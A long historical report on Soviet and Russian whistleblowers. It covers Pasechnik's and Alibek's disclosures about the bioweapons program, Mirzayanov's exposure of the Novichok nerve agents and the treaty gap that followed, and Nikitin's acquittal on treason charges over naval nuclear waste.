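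Pasechnik's rank made him a better witness than Vanunu on how the parts of the program fit together, but Davis mentions no photographs or documents like those Vanunu brought. Until Western experts could visit the sites, the main reasons to believe him seem to have been his position and the fit between his account and what analysts already knew. Western analysts did follow up what he told them, even when it embarrassed their own side. According to the University of Maryland slides, a remark by Pasechnik led to the rediscovery of the old FBI and Army deception, and then to a CIA study of what Soviet officials had believed after 1969.

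The sceptics Davis describes were academics who had attacked the earlier assessments. They had never heard of Pasechnik, so they could not judge his testimony. Davis names no one in intelligence who disbelieved Pasechnik.

Pasechnik changed those assessments greatly. Leitenberg and Zilinskas judge that Western intelligence on the program was meagre and often of dubious value in the 1970s, and only a little better in the 1980s. Before he defected, much of the American case rested on a single outbreak. Within seven months of his defection, the British and American governments had told Moscow that it had a large secret program.

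### Private protests

Soviet officials knew what Pasechnik could reveal and began preparing for questions. *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) published papers kept by Vitaly Katayev, who had worked for the Communist Party's Central Committee. In January 1990 the foreign ministry suggested telling the West that the Sverdlovsk accident was under investigation, and perhaps exchanging some information with the Americans. The defence minister, Dmitri Yazov, objected that this would contradict all the government's statements that it had never had biological weapons. The foreign ministry backed down the next day.

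On 14 May the British and American ambassadors delivered a joint protest in Moscow. Lev Zaikov, who oversaw the arms industry for the Politburo, wrote to Mikhail Gorbachev about the program the next day, but his account was so selective that Hoffman cites it as evidence that Soviet officials were lying to one another as well as to foreigners. On 17 May US Secretary of State James Baker raised the matter with the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, in a limousine during a sightseeing trip. Shevardnadze said he didn't think it could be so but would check. In August he told Baker, "We have no biological weapons," using a script that officials had drafted in Zaikov's office.

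Alibek, then Biopreparat's deputy director, brought the foreign ministry the Soviet government's written reply. According to the slides, Viktor Karpov, a deputy minister, told him that he knew what Alibek did and that "none of what is written here is true". The government sent its denials anyway.

Leitenberg counts as many as fifteen occasions between May 1990 and July 1991 on which senior British and American figures pressed Gorbachev or Shevardnadze to end the program. He says Politburo documents prove that Gorbachev knew about it. Hoffman is more cautious about what Gorbachev knew before Zaikov's letter. Gorbachev went on denying the program for more than a year after the letter. If the Soviet records of their talks are accurate, President George Bush may have made that easier by repeatedly saying that he wasn't sure.

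The two governments kept all this from the public because they wanted Gorbachev's cooperation on other matters and did not want to weaken him. Germany was reuniting, the Baltic republics were demanding independence, and Gorbachev was losing ground to hardliners. Davis recalled that the message to Moscow was "we are not going to attack you publicly", and that the aim was to let both sides resolve the problem. Western leaders later showed Boris Yeltsin the same consideration.

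Ten years of public accusations over Sverdlovsk had produced only denials, while the private approach got Western experts into Soviet laboratories about fifteen months after Pasechnik arrived. But privacy also let Soviet leaders lie with few consequences, and it left scientists outside government arguing about Sverdlovsk without the best evidence. The Spectator (1993) said in January of that year that Pasechnik's name had never before appeared in the British press.

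### The visits of January 1991

A small British and American team spent two weeks in the Soviet Union in January 1991, visiting four supposedly civilian sites, one in Leningrad, two south of Moscow and one in Siberia. The team knew what it was looking for, and the hosts were aware of this. Davis, who was on the team, said the hosts used up much of the fixed schedule with long speeches. They banned video and insisted on taking any photographs themselves. They had also cleaned the laboratories and removed whatever incriminating material they could.

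At one site the visitors came to a large steel test chamber with no working light. The hosts said the bulb had gone, or that the switch was broken. When a colleague handed Davis a small torch, a Soviet official seized his hand and would not let go for several minutes. The inner door of the chamber had deep dents, which Davis took as a sign of tests with explosives. His hosts said workmen had hammered the door because it fitted badly. At Vector, a question about smallpox halted the tour for about an hour while officials made telephone calls, after which they denied having any.

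The same equipment can serve medicine, defence or weapons, so the hosts did not need a good explanation for everything. If they could not call something commercial research, they called it defensive. Davis added that they could also refuse to show commercial work on grounds of business secrecy.

The visitors knew from Pasechnik where to go and what to ask, but they could not make their hosts answer and had no power to search. They came home more suspicious than before but without an admission, and Gorbachev's government did not change its account.

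A Soviet delegation that included Alibek made a return visit to the United States in December 1991. At Pine Bluff, Arkansas, they saw the rusting remains of an American weapons plant. Davis thought some of them accepted that the American program was over, but that others persuaded the new Russian leadership that the United States could restart it within months.

### Yeltsin's admissions

Yeltsin had been the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk during the outbreak. In February 1992, as president of Russia, he told Bush privately that the American accusations were correct and that the anthrax had come from a weapons facility. He repeated this to a Russian newspaper that spring, about two and a half years after Pasechnik's defection. When the interviewer asked why he had kept quiet, Yeltsin replied that, first of all, nobody had asked him.

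Leitenberg says that the United States forced the public admission. In April Yeltsin banned the program by decree and promised the British and Americans that he would dismiss the officials who had run it, but he never did. One of the men he had promised to remove, Anatoly Kuntsevich, headed the commission that was supposed to ensure Russia complied.

Another scientist from Pasechnik's institute soon defected too. After this and other defections, the British and American governments said the program was still running, and in September 1992 they got Russia to sign a trilateral statement. Russia admitted that the Soviet Union had broken the treaty and promised access to both military and civilian biological sites. Visits to civilian sites between 1992 and 1994 confirmed much of what the British and Americans had suspected.

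No one ever inspected the main military laboratories. The agreement gave Russia matching rights to visit Western sites, which Britain had opposed, and Russian negotiators used these rights to slow the process down. They demanded access to American military medical laboratories overseas and wanted detailed rules and definitions agreed before anyone could visit a defence ministry site in Russia. The talks ended in 1996 without agreement.

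Western aid worked better at the civilian institutes. The United States and the European Union paid to convert them to ordinary research, which gave outsiders regular access. The three main military laboratories remained closed, and Leitenberg says there is no way of knowing what they do. The subject was in the news again as recently as October, in Euronews' *Death in Russian lab raises questions over bioweapon research* (2026).

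Zilinskas (2016) writes in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* that senior officials under Vladimir Putin have since contradicted Yeltsin's admission by describing the Soviet program as purely defensive. Russia has also made it a crime to reveal information about the offensive work.

### Alibek as a second witness

Kanatjan Alibekov, who shortened his name to Ken Alibek, was an army colonel and microbiologist. He ran one of the program's largest production plants before becoming deputy director of Biopreparat. He left for the United States with his wife and three children in the autumn of 1992.

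Alibek told American intelligence that at least 30,000 scientists had worked on biological weapons at dozens of sites. Pasechnik had seen the program from a research institute, while Alibek knew its headquarters and factories, so Alibek's account confirmed Pasechnik's description of Biopreparat and added much about production. The Americans could check some of it in person. Alibek had worked at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan, where the Soviet government had built a large plant after the Sverdlovsk accident. In 1995, after Kazakhstan became independent, an American team visited the plant and saw how big it was.

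Alibek's evidence was only partly independent of Pasechnik's, which limited its value as corroboration. The two men came from the same organisation, and Alibek had seen the Western accusations based on Pasechnik's evidence because he had carried the Soviet reply to them. Yeltsin had also admitted the violation before Alibek left Russia. Even so, Alibek's evidence made it much harder to dismiss Pasechnik as a fraud or an exaggerator, and it gave details that the Russian government still refused to provide. The other defector from Pasechnik's institute had left recently enough to help show that Yeltsin's ban was not working.

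Specialists dispute several of Alibek's public claims, including that the Soviet Union had developed germ warheads for the SS-18, a missile that could reach the United States. Davis also spoke of germ-carrying missiles as a Soviet achievement. But Alibek had not mentioned the SS-18 system in his debriefings, according to the University of Maryland slides. Leitenberg and Zilinskas concluded that nobody ever completed or tested such a system, and the delivery systems they could confirm did not have the range to reach the American mainland, except for Alaska. The slides also dismiss as spurious the allegation in Alibek's memoir that the Red Army used biological weapons at Stalingrad in 1942.

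The Los Angeles Times' *Selling the threat of bioterrorism* (2007) reported similar doubts among American officials. Philip Russell, a retired army general who had advised the Bush administration on smallpox, was sure Alibek had first-hand knowledge of Soviet anthrax production. But Russell found him "more fanciful than precise" on genetically engineered smallpox, because Alibek, when pressed, turned out to have heard about it from someone else. Alibek said he had based those remarks on Russian scientific articles. Soviet scientists did spend years trying to combine viruses, so the dispute is over how far they got.

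He also appears to have been wrong about weapons spreading to other countries. He said that Russian specialists had gone to Iraq and that Iraq might have smallpox. As the American invasion began in March 2003, he said there was "no doubt in my mind" that Saddam Hussein had weapons of mass destruction. Searchers found no biological weapons there. Leitenberg reports almost no proliferation from the Soviet program. The slides identify ten or twelve people who went to Iran, none of them from Biopreparat's four main institutes.

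These errors resemble Vanunu's unproven claims about uranium enrichment in areas he could not enter. Zilinskas explains that Biopreparat's managers did not have clearance for the highest-level decisions and learned some of what they knew about the military side from casual conversations with army scientists. That leaves historians unsure even which countries the weapons were meant for. The officers who would know have either kept silent or denied that the program was offensive.

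Alibek also had money at stake. By his own count, he and the organisations that employed him received about $28 million in federal grants and contracts, much of it for research into defences against the dangers he described. Former officials say he strongly influenced American biodefence policy. He lent his name to immune-system pills sold on the internet, and in 2003 he promoted a theory that smallpox vaccination might protect against HIV, after two leading medical journals had rejected the research. He resigned from George Mason University in 2006 after a dispute over his company's share of research grants, and in 2007 he was raising money for a drug factory in Ukraine.

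This makes Alibek's later statements harder to rely on, but it doesn't discredit what he told his debriefers in 1992, before he had a business to promote. In 1999 he wrote that much of the Soviet program remained viable, and in 2000 that four military sites were still active. But on a visit to Kazakhstan in 2005, he said Russia had stopped all such work by the early 1990s. Charles Bailey, a former army colonel who had befriended Alibek and helped build his reputation, told the newspaper that the contradiction made him reassess Alibek's earlier warnings about other countries.

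Pasechnik never had that kind of public career. He settled in a village in Wiltshire and died in November 2001, aged 64, according to *Vladimir Pasechnik, 64, Germ Expert Who Defected* (Saxon, 2001). Davis, his former debriefer, told *The New York Times* that the cause was a stroke.

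## What did Vil Mirzayanov's exposure of the Novichok nerve agents achieve?

Vil Mirzayanov stayed in Russia and told newspapers what he knew, whereas Pasechnik and Alibek had left and told foreign governments. In September 1992 he and another chemist revealed that a Moscow institute had secretly developed nerve agents, now called Novichok, that were deadlier than any in the American arsenal. Other scientists from the program backed him up, and the Russian government prosecuted him for seventeen months before dropping the case. His disclosure had much less effect on the weapons themselves. The treaty that bans chemical weapons did not list the agents until 27 years after he revealed them, by which time attackers had used one in the English city of Salisbury.

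### A chemist who looked for leaks

Mirzayanov, a physical chemist from Russia's Tatar minority, spent about 26 years at GosNIIOKhT, the institute that developed most of the country's chemical weapons. The only sign outside its concrete building was for a cancer clinic in one corner, according to *Baltimore Sun* reports that Lowry reposted in *Novichuk* (2018).

His speciality was measuring tiny traces of poison in air, water and soil. He told the magazine *New Times*, in an interview translated in the Foreign Broadcast Information Service's *Arms Control* (1992), that he spent his last five years heading the institute's department for countering foreign technical intelligence, and that the work was mostly chemistry. A foreign intelligence service that found traces of a new agent in the institute's fumes or waste water might work out what the institute was making, so his department had to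 find the traces first. He therefore knew about both the new agents and the pollution. He had taken the job for the money. He told the Latvian broadcaster LSM in 2020 that he never made the agents himself but took part in research and tests.

Mirzayanov gave several reasons for speaking out. He had come to believe that chemical weapons did nothing for Russia's defence and endangered people living near the plants, according to the publisher's biography for his memoir *State Secrets* (2008). He and his colleagues had asked the military how it would use the weapons and never got an intelligible answer. He described a 1964 flood that washed nerve-agent waste from a Volgograd factory into the Volga, killing fish as far downstream as Astrakhan. Staff at his own institute had also buried its stock of mustard gas and lewisite in the grounds during the German advance on Moscow in 1941, and his co-author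 believed shells were still there.

The deception angered him too. The Soviet government announced in 1987 that it had stopped making chemical weapons, but Mirzayanov said it kept producing an older nerve agent for at least two more years. In the spring of 1991, Gorbachev secretly awarded the Lenin Prize to the officials behind the new agents. One of them was General Anatoly Kuntsevich, whom Yeltsin later put in charge of both chemical and biological disarmament. Mirzayanov concluded that the program mainly served "chemical generals" who wanted budgets and medals.

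Mirzayanov first complained inside the institute, without success. In October 1991 he published a short article in the Moscow newspaper *Kuranty* that hinted at the program. Nobody in the West reacted, but his superiors noticed. His wife, Nuria, said in the Los Angeles Times' *Jailed Russian Chemist Is Free-Speech Hero* (1992) that he was among the first to lose their jobs when the institute cut staff early in 1992.

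### The disclosures of September 1992

Lev Fyodorov, an environmental campaigner and a chemist at the Russian Academy of Sciences, persuaded Mirzayanov to try again. Fyodorov had never worked at the institute or signed a secrecy pledge there, so he risked less. On 15 September the two men visited Will Englund, the *Baltimore Sun*'s Moscow correspondent. They had already arranged to publish in *Moscow News*, a liberal weekly, but Englund recalled in the NZ Herald that they thought a report in the West would give them some protection. The *Sun* published his story the next day, and their own article, "Poisoned Politics", appeared in the *Moscow News* issue dated 20 September.

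They reported that the institute had created a nerve agent far more toxic than VX, the deadliest then known, and that factories had made an industrial batch of it. They said the institute had also developed a binary weapon, which keeps two less dangerous chemicals apart until launch. Field tests on a remote plateau in Uzbekistan had ended only that year, after the country had become independent. Mirzayanov doubted that Uzbekistan's president knew about them.

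Mirzayanov and his co-author did not publish any formulas or name the substance, according to Green Left's *Secret trial of Russian scientist*. Leaving these out made the article safer to publish but gave outside chemists little to check. Englund consulted Western experts before he filed his story and found them sceptical, "to put it mildly". Mirzayanov suspected that the Bush administration did not want to admit, just before an election, that Moscow had deceived it.

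Englund then found more of the institute's scientists. On 18 October he published a longer article that gave the program's code name, Foliant, and named one of the agents, Novichok No. 5. It quoted Eduard Sarkisian, a toxicologist who still worked at the institute, and reported that research was continuing.

### Other witnesses

Andrei Zheleznyakov, one of the scientists Englund interviewed, was injured in 1987 when a leak in his laboratory exposed him to a minute amount of the agent. He staggered out with his vision "seared by brilliant colours and hallucinations", as Englund wrote. He never fully recovered, and he died about six years after the accident, according to *The Secret Folio* (2018), a report by the Russian investigative website Proekt. His injury supported the claim that the institute had been handling a new and extremely dangerous poison, but it could not show how much of the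 agent existed or whether anyone had put it in a bomb.

Vladimir Uglev had made some of the agents at the institute's branch in Shikhany, a closed town near the Volga. In February 1993 he told several newspapers that the branch had developed a nerve agent at least five times as potent as VX. He said he had come forward to support Mirzayanov. As a town councillor he had legal immunity, which his former boss asked the council to remove. In June security officers visited *New Times* and *Moscow News* and demanded their notes and tapes of him.

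Vladimir Petrenko, a former army lieutenant, said officers at Shikhany had made him inhale an unnamed poison in 1982. Proekt later obtained court rulings that confirmed the experiment but found it had not harmed him. Nobody has established what he inhaled, so his story is weaker evidence for Novichok than the other two.

The witnesses disagreed on some important points. Uglev told Proekt that the chemists had failed to produce a working binary version and that officials had won their Lenin Prizes by pretending otherwise. He said Kuntsevich had admitted this to him in 1995. If Uglev is right, the binary weapon that made headlines in 1992 did not exist, although the agents did. Their estimates of how much the program produced also differ, from about 200 kilograms (Uglev) to 10 tonnes (Mirzayanov).

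### Arrest and trial

Early on 22 October 1992, agents of the Security Ministry, the KGB's successor, came to the homes of Mirzayanov, Fyodorov and Sarkisian. Mirzayanov wanted witnesses, so he phoned journalists and a human rights activist before he opened the door. The agents released the other two men that evening but held Mirzayanov in Lefortovo prison for 11 days, where he could not see his wife or lawyer. Prosecutors charged him with divulging state secrets, which carried two to five years in prison.

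Mirzayanov's lawyer, Aleksandr Asnis, had no security clearance, so he could not read the rule his client had supposedly broken. A senior prosecutor told the newspaper *Izvestia* that the facts in Mirzayanov's article were on a government list of secrets. But the writer David Wise reported that chemical weapons were not on the list at the time of the arrest, and that Prime Minister Viktor Chernomyrdin added them retroactively in March 1993. US senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan read Wise's article into the Congressional Record (Moynihan, *Russia's Secret Nerve Gas*, 1994). Alexander Nikitin's lawyers later faced secret decrees too.

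In April 1993 the Security Ministry summoned Englund to Lefortovo and questioned him for four hours. Englund recalled that the investigator typed up questions he had not asked and answers Englund had not given. Englund refused to sign the transcript, but his interpreter, a former political prisoner named Andrei Mironov, signed it, which later allowed Mironov to testify that it was false.

The trial opened behind closed doors on 6 January 1994, six days before President Bill Clinton was due in Moscow. The Christian Science Monitor's *Trial of Scientist Raises Doubts About Russian Freedoms* reported that it adjourned after half an hour because Asnis and a judge were ill. When it resumed on 24 January, Mirzayanov refused to take part, arguing that Russia's new constitution barred prosecution under unpublished laws. The court ruled that it did not need to know which secrets he had divulged, and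 ordered his arrest. He spent about another month in jail. At one session, the prosecutor complained that journalists and activists, who were waiting quietly behind a line of armed troops, had prevented guards from bringing Mirzayanov in, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Moscow Trial Halted Over Calm Reporters' 'Circus-Like' Behavior*.

By then the case had become a diplomatic embarrassment. The American ambassador, Thomas Pickering, said it seemed strange to prosecute someone for "telling the truth about an activity which is contrary to a treaty obligation". Germany also pressed Moscow, according to Englund. The court sent the case back for further investigation, and the authorities freed Mirzayanov on 22 February. The Los Angeles Times' *Chemical Arms Whistle-Blower Cleared* reported that the foreign minister then said Yeltsin was eager to see the case end. A week later, on 11 March,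 the prosecutor general dropped the charges.

Foreign pressure probably helped him most, but Moscow newspapers had also defended him on their front pages, and the new constitution had weakened the legal case against him. Mirzayanov believed that publicity had got him out of Lefortovo in 1992, before most of the foreign protests.

He then sued, and in June 1994 a Moscow district court ordered the prosecutor's office and his old institute to pay him 30 million roubles, about $15,500. Human rights activists thought it was the first time a Russian or Soviet citizen had won such a case against the prosecutor, according to The Moscow Times' *Landmark Court Case Won by Mirzayanov*. A month later the city court overturned the award, partly on the ground that the law did not provide compensation for emotional harm, according to the newspaper's *Court Overturns Award for Mirzayanov*.

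### A prosecution that supported his story

Kuntsevich had called the articles "slanders". Fyodorov asked his interrogator at Lefortovo, "If it's all a lie, as Kuntsevich says, then why am I here?" and got no answer. Within a week the newspaper *Trud* wrote that the arrests indicated the article was true, since invented facts could hardly be state secrets.

Officials then changed their defence. On 30 October Kuntsevich told the army newspaper that Russia was not producing chemical weapons, but that no agreement in force banned research and testing. He had a point, because the 1990 agreement with Washington to stop production was still unratified and states had not yet signed the new global treaty. Higgins noted in *Whistle-blower emerges from jail in Moscow* (1994) that such research would break pledges by Gorbachev and Yeltsin, but not international agreements.

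The prosecution also produced better evidence than the arrest itself. Proekt obtained an April 1993 letter to investigators in which the chief of the General Staff, Mikhail Kolesnikov, described the damage Mirzayanov had done through "unilateral disclosure of the results of our chemical weapons research and development". Kolesnikov complained that Mirzayanov had given details that Russia would not provide even in its future declarations under the treaty. He had privately confirmed the research and indicated that Russia did not intend to reveal all of it. Proekt also found papers in the case file showing that the Soviet leadership had approved the Foliant program. This evidence does not settle the dispute over the binary weapon, and the letter did not become public until 2018.

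### Why the treaty did not list the agents

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans any toxic chemical that a state makes or keeps for use as a weapon, whether or not the treaty names it. Its schedules list chemicals that states must declare even for permitted uses and that inspectors routinely check. A Novichok bomb would have been illegal from the start, but because the agents were not on the schedules, inspectors had no routine reason to look for them or for the chemicals used to make them.

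Fyodorov pointed this out in 1992, saying that Russia was acting dishonourably but not technically violating the draft treaty, and that the negotiations should start again. A classified Pentagon report, later leaked to *The Washington Times*, also found that the lists did not cover the formulas. Waller, in *The chemical weapons coverup*, concluded that the weapons were therefore technically legal, while the Clinton administration replied that the treaty banned them "in spirit". Both understated the treaty's reach, because its general definition covers the weapons. Their absence from the lists left a gap only in inspection.

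The omission was partly due to timing, since negotiators in Geneva had agreed on the text less than two weeks before Mirzayanov's article appeared. They had listed the agents they knew about, and the Russian delegation had not told them about the new ones. Adding an agent later would have required a chemical description, which Mirzayanov had withheld and Russia would not supply.

Some Western governments could probably have supplied one. German news organisations reported in 2018 that Germany's foreign intelligence service had obtained a sample from a Russian scientist in the 1990s and that the German government had shared what it learned with close allies. None of these governments proposed adding the agents to the lists, even after Mirzayanov published formulas in his 2008 memoir. In a 2009 cable that WikiLeaks later released, the State Department told American diplomats to avoid discussing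 the book and to say they were unfamiliar with the issue. In 2013 scientific advisers to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which runs the treaty's inspections, said they had too little information to comment on whether Novichok agents existed.

Western officials may have feared that listing the agents would advertise the formulas to other states. They were also relying on Russia to destroy the 40,000 tonnes of older chemical weapons it had declared, and may not have wanted a quarrel over a program it denied having. Both concerns were real, but their silence left most of the treaty's members without an agreed basis for detecting the agents.

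In March 2018 someone put a Novichok agent on the front door of Sergei Skripal, a former Russian military intelligence officer living in Salisbury. He and his daughter Yulia survived. Dawn Sturgess, a local woman, died that July after her partner gave her a perfume bottle that contained the poison. In November 2019 the treaty's members agreed to add the Novichok agents to the most restrictive list, based on a joint proposal from the United States, Canada and the Netherlands and another from Russia. These were the first additions to the lists since the treaty began.

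The Novichok additions to the Chemical Weapons Convention's lists took effect in June 2020. That August someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny, and OPCW laboratories identified a substance that resembled the newly listed agents but was not itself listed. Such gaps are always likely, because chemists can alter a molecule faster than the treaty's 193 member governments can amend the lists.

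Governments acted because of the Salisbury attack rather than Mirzayanov's disclosure, although they had known the essentials for more than two decades. His account did make it easier for Britain to explain to the public in 2018 what the poison was and where it came from.

### The argument over publishing the formulas

Mirzayanov withheld the chemistry in 1992 but published formulas in *State Secrets* sixteen years later, when he was living in the United States. Critics object that a book for general readers should not describe the composition of such weapons, because hostile governments and terrorists can read it too. Mirzayanov told LSM that amateurs, terrorists and countries without the right experience could not make the agents. Uglev disagrees, and told Proekt that a competent chemistry graduate student with the right equipment could do it. Uglev's opinion carries more weight on this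 point because he has made the agents and Mirzayanov has not, though Uglev worked in a state laboratory with specialists around him.

Publication may also have had benefits. Governments could not list the agents without describing them, and doctors and laboratories need to know what to look for. In 2016 Iranian chemists reported making tiny amounts of several Novichok-type compounds so that laboratories could recognise them. Their work supports the argument that publishing helps defence, but it also shows that chemists outside the Russian program could make the agents.

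The poison had left the program long before the book came out. The Russian banker Ivan Kivelidi died in 1995 after someone put a nerve agent on his telephone handset. Prosecutors said Leonid Rink, a laboratory head at Shikhany, had made it, and Uglev and Mirzayanov both thought the formula in the case file was a Novichok agent. A security officer testified that he had suspected Rink of making an illicit poison, but that his superiors said they could not charge him because the substance was too new to be on Russia's list of poisons. Secrecy had kept it off that list, just as it had kept Novichok agents off the treaty's lists.

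No public evidence connects any poisoning to someone who worked from *State Secrets*. The book's one clear harm came after Salisbury, when Russian officials cited it to argue that almost any country could have made the poison. The main benefit, control under the treaty, depended on governments, which avoided the subject for ten years after the book came out in 2008. Mirzayanov could not have been sure they would, but an insider who publishes hazardous details to force governments to act takes the risk that they will do nothing.

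### Russia's denials and Mirzayanov's life abroad

Russia announced in 2017 that it had destroyed all its chemical weapons, and it denies any part in the Salisbury attack, according to The Citizen. In 2018 its ambassador to the OPCW, Alexander Shulgin, said that Moscow had never worked on such an agent. Rink contradicted him, telling a Russian state news agency that he had helped create it, though he doubted that Russia had carried out the attack (The Moscow Times, *Soviet Scientist Behind Nerve Agent Rules Out Russian Hand in Spy Scandal*). Russia has since helped write the rules that restrict these agents, but it has not acknowledged the program that Mirzayanov described.

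It is hard to tell whether his disclosure slowed that program. In October 1992 the *Sun* reported that Yeltsin's government was already cutting the institute's funds and that the work might end within months for lack of money.

Mirzayanov moved to the United States in the mid-1990s and took a post at Rutgers University. In October 2020, when he was 85 and still living in the United States, he told LSM that he did not try to justify his years at the institute. He also said the world still did not know how much of the agents Russia had made or where it kept them.

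## How did Alexander Nikitin defeat a treason charge over the Northern Fleet's nuclear waste?

Russian prosecutors dropped their case against Mirzayanov before any court had ruled on the secret rules behind it. Alexander Nikitin's lawyers challenged the same kind of secrecy and won. Kudrik (2000), who worked with Nikitin at the Norwegian environmental group Bellona, called the verdict the first full acquittal on a treason charge in the history of the Russian security police. The judges acquitted Nikitin mainly because Russia had no valid list of state secrets in 1995, when he wrote about accidents on nuclear submarines. The government adopted a valid list within months, so the ruling has protected few people since.

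### The report and the visit to the Naval Academy

Nikitin served in the Northern Fleet until 1985 and later inspected naval reactors for the Defence Ministry. He retired in 1992 as a captain, sold cars in St Petersburg and applied to emigrate to Canada. In 1994 a researcher in Norway who had once worked for American intelligence introduced him to Bellona. The group asked him to review its first report on radioactive pollution in north-west Russia, then paid him $1,200 to help write the second, *The Russian Northern Fleet: Sources of Radioactive Contamination*. It described the dangers of the fleet's submarines and stored nuclear waste.

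Nikitin wrote a section on submarine reactors and contributed to the chapter on accidents, including a 1968 reactor accident on the submarine K-27 and a 1982 coolant leak on K-123. He told the court that he had used open sources or had known that information on the subject had been published.

Some of the trial evidence complicated Nikitin's defence, as the verdict translated in Bellona's *Nikitin case* (2000) shows. On 8 August 1995 Nikitin entered the Naval Academy in St Petersburg with an officer's card he had kept after retiring. A lecturer he knew had borrowed four secret and top-secret books on submarine accidents from the academy's library, and Nikitin copied notes from some of them. The FSB, Russia's domestic security service, was listening to his telephone calls. Under questioning, he conceded that some of the information in the report came from the books.

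Military experts told the court that 60 to 70 percent of Nikitin's material was available in open sources, but that prior publication made no difference to whether it was secret. The judges read the published literature themselves and found the reactor cooling system described in a naval journal from April 1995, and the K-27 and K-123 accidents in books on general sale. They did not list a published source for every other accident, so Nikitin's claim that the material was already public is well supported for the reactors and those two submarines but unproven for the rest.

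### Eight indictments

On 5 October 1995 the FSB raided Bellona's office in Murmansk, questioned more than sixty people about the report and searched Nikitin's flat. It arrested him on 6 February 1996 and insisted that his lawyer have FSB security clearance. The Constitutional Court ruled that he could choose his own lawyer, and he kept Yuri Schmidt. According to Amnesty International, he spent ten months in custody before the prosecutor general's office intervened to get him released, and he then could not leave St Petersburg.

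In January 1997 a deputy prosecutor general told the FSB not to base the indictment on secret legislation, but the FSB ignored him, according to a chronology by Human Rights Watch. Its seventh indictment, in May 1998, no longer cited specific points of the secret decrees but still depended on them. That month, unknown men followed Nikitin around the city, slashed his tyres three times and told one of his lawyers to "stay away from this case". The FSB denied involvement.

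The trial opened in October 1998. After four days of hearings, Judge Sergei Golets sent the case back because the indictment was too vague. He told investigators to find out whether the information could have come from open sources. Prosecutors objected that they had already done enough, while Nikitin's lawyers wanted the charges dropped. The Supreme Court left the order in place in February 1999. Jamestown Foundation's *Accused Former Navy Officer Suffers Legal Setback* (1999) quoted Nikitin's fear that the investigation could continue "without an end".

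The FSB commissioned a fourth expert evaluation, which again relied on secret decrees, according to *FSB To Use Secret Retroactive Military Decrees Against Aleksandr Nikitin* (1999). An eighth indictment followed. The City Court acquitted Nikitin on 29 December 1999, and the Supreme Court upheld the verdict on 17 April 2000. The prosecutor general then asked the court's highest panel, the Presidium, to reopen the case, but it refused on 13 September 2000, partly because investigators had already had a chance to correct the faults he cited.

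### Why the charges failed

Russia's 1993 constitution requires a federal law to define the list of state secrets. It also forbids courts to apply unpublished rules that affect citizens' rights, or to punish people for acts that were not offences at the time. Nikitin finished his work for Bellona in September 1995. Prosecutors and their experts relied on five sets of rules, and each had a defect:

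| Rule | Date | Published? | Defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| State secrets law | July 1993 | Yes | Listed only what officials *could* classify |
| Defence Ministry decree 071 | September 1993 | No | Secret |
| President's list of secrets | November 1995 | Yes | Issued after Nikitin had finished |
| Defence Ministry decree 055 | August 1996 | No | Secret, and issued after his arrest |
| Amended state secrets law | October 1997 | Yes | Adopted two years too late |

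The City Court concluded that Russia had no legal definition of a state secret between 12 December 1993 and 30 November 1995. Parliament had warned in October 1995 that this gap left law enforcement without a legal basis for protecting secrets. One of the prosecution's experts told the judges that his commission had used only the two secret decrees to decide what was classified.

Prosecutors argued on appeal that Nikitin had signed a secrecy pledge before he retired. The Supreme Court rejected this argument because no valid list of secrets existed when he worked on the report. In its decision, translated in Bellona's *Supreme Court verdict* (2000), the court added that the treason law in force in 1995 covered passing secrets to a foreign state but not to a foreign organisation such as Bellona.

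The investigation was also careless. The officer who searched Nikitin's flat and took his notebook had not been assigned to the case, so the City Court excluded the evidence from the search. The judges could not establish which draft of the report the military experts had read. The case file listed the report's length as 90, 97, 99 and 104 pages in different places.

Bellona's legal adviser, Gauslaa (2000), rejected press claims that Nikitin had escaped through a "hole in the law". The state secrets law forbids officials from classifying information about the environment or about accidents that endanger public health. Gauslaa argued that Nikitin would therefore have won even under the later rules. The City Court cited this exemption, but the Supreme Court did not discuss it in its decision, which rests mainly on the missing list.

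The environmental defence would have been harder to win on its own. A panel from the regional environmental agency found that the accident section had nothing to do with ecology, although the agency's chairman said it had no authority to make such assessments. The lecturer who supplied the books testified that Nikitin had told him they contained nothing about environmental problems.

### The fight over decree 055

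Nikitin next challenged decree 055, because the FSB was using it against other people. On 12 September 2001 the Supreme Court's military panel annulled ten of the decree's provisions, holding that rules affecting citizens' rights had to be registered with the state. Gauslaa (2001) reported that when the Defence Ministry's lawyers claimed the decree had not violated Nikitin's rights, one judge pointed out that the state had prosecuted him, a civilian, for breaking it.

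The victory lasted six months, until the Presidium cancelled the ruling on 27 March 2002 and ordered a new hearing (Gauslaa, 2002). Lawyers for Grigory Pasko, a naval journalist, had meanwhile persuaded the military panel to annul the whole decree, but appeal judges reinstated it in May, according to *Supreme Court reinstates decree used to jail investigative journalist* (Committee to Protect Journalists, 2002). The ministry also replaced it with another secret decree. That same month the Supreme Court refused to consider Nikitin's renewed complaint because the ministry had already cancelled the old decree, and the court's appeals board upheld the refusal in September (Digges, 2002). Nikitin said he had got what he wanted, since decree 055 no longer had legal force, but that nobody outside the ministry knew what the new one contained.

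Nikitin had more success challenging the rules on reopening acquittals. In July 2002 the Constitutional Court ruled in his case that prosecutors could not overturn a final acquittal just because the original investigation had been incomplete.

### Why Pasko lost

Pasko was a serving officer who worked for the Pacific Fleet's newspaper. He reported on the fleet's dumping of nuclear waste at sea and supplied material to Japanese journalists. The FSB arrested him in November 1997. A military court convicted him of abuse of power in 1999 and released him under an amnesty, but both sides appealed. In December 2001, after a second trial, the same court convicted him of treason and sentenced him to four years.

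Pasko was convicted of treason over notes he had taken at a meeting about naval exercises, although the Committee to Protect Journalists described the charge as being about nuclear dumping. The judges thought he meant to give the notes to a Japanese journalist, but he never did. The court acquitted him on everything else, including a list of submarine accidents, which was the material closest to Nikitin's, because such information was already public.

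Pasko argued that the Nikitin rulings should have cleared him completely. The Supreme Court had said in April 2000 that Russia had no constitutionally valid list of secrets until October 1997, a month after he took his notes. But Russian judges treated keeping the notes as a continuing offence that ended only with his arrest that November. The European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Pasko v. Russia* (2009) went further, accepting the president's published list of November 1995 as a sufficient legal basis. The court also noted that Pasko had read decree 055 and signed for it in 1996, so he could not claim not to know about it. He had left prison on parole in January 2003.

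Nikitin, a retired officer writing in 1995, therefore had a defence that Pasko, a serving officer taking notes in 1997, did not. Pasko's case also shows that the FSB could still win a conviction on other grounds even when courts threw out charges over public information.

### Treason trials in 2026

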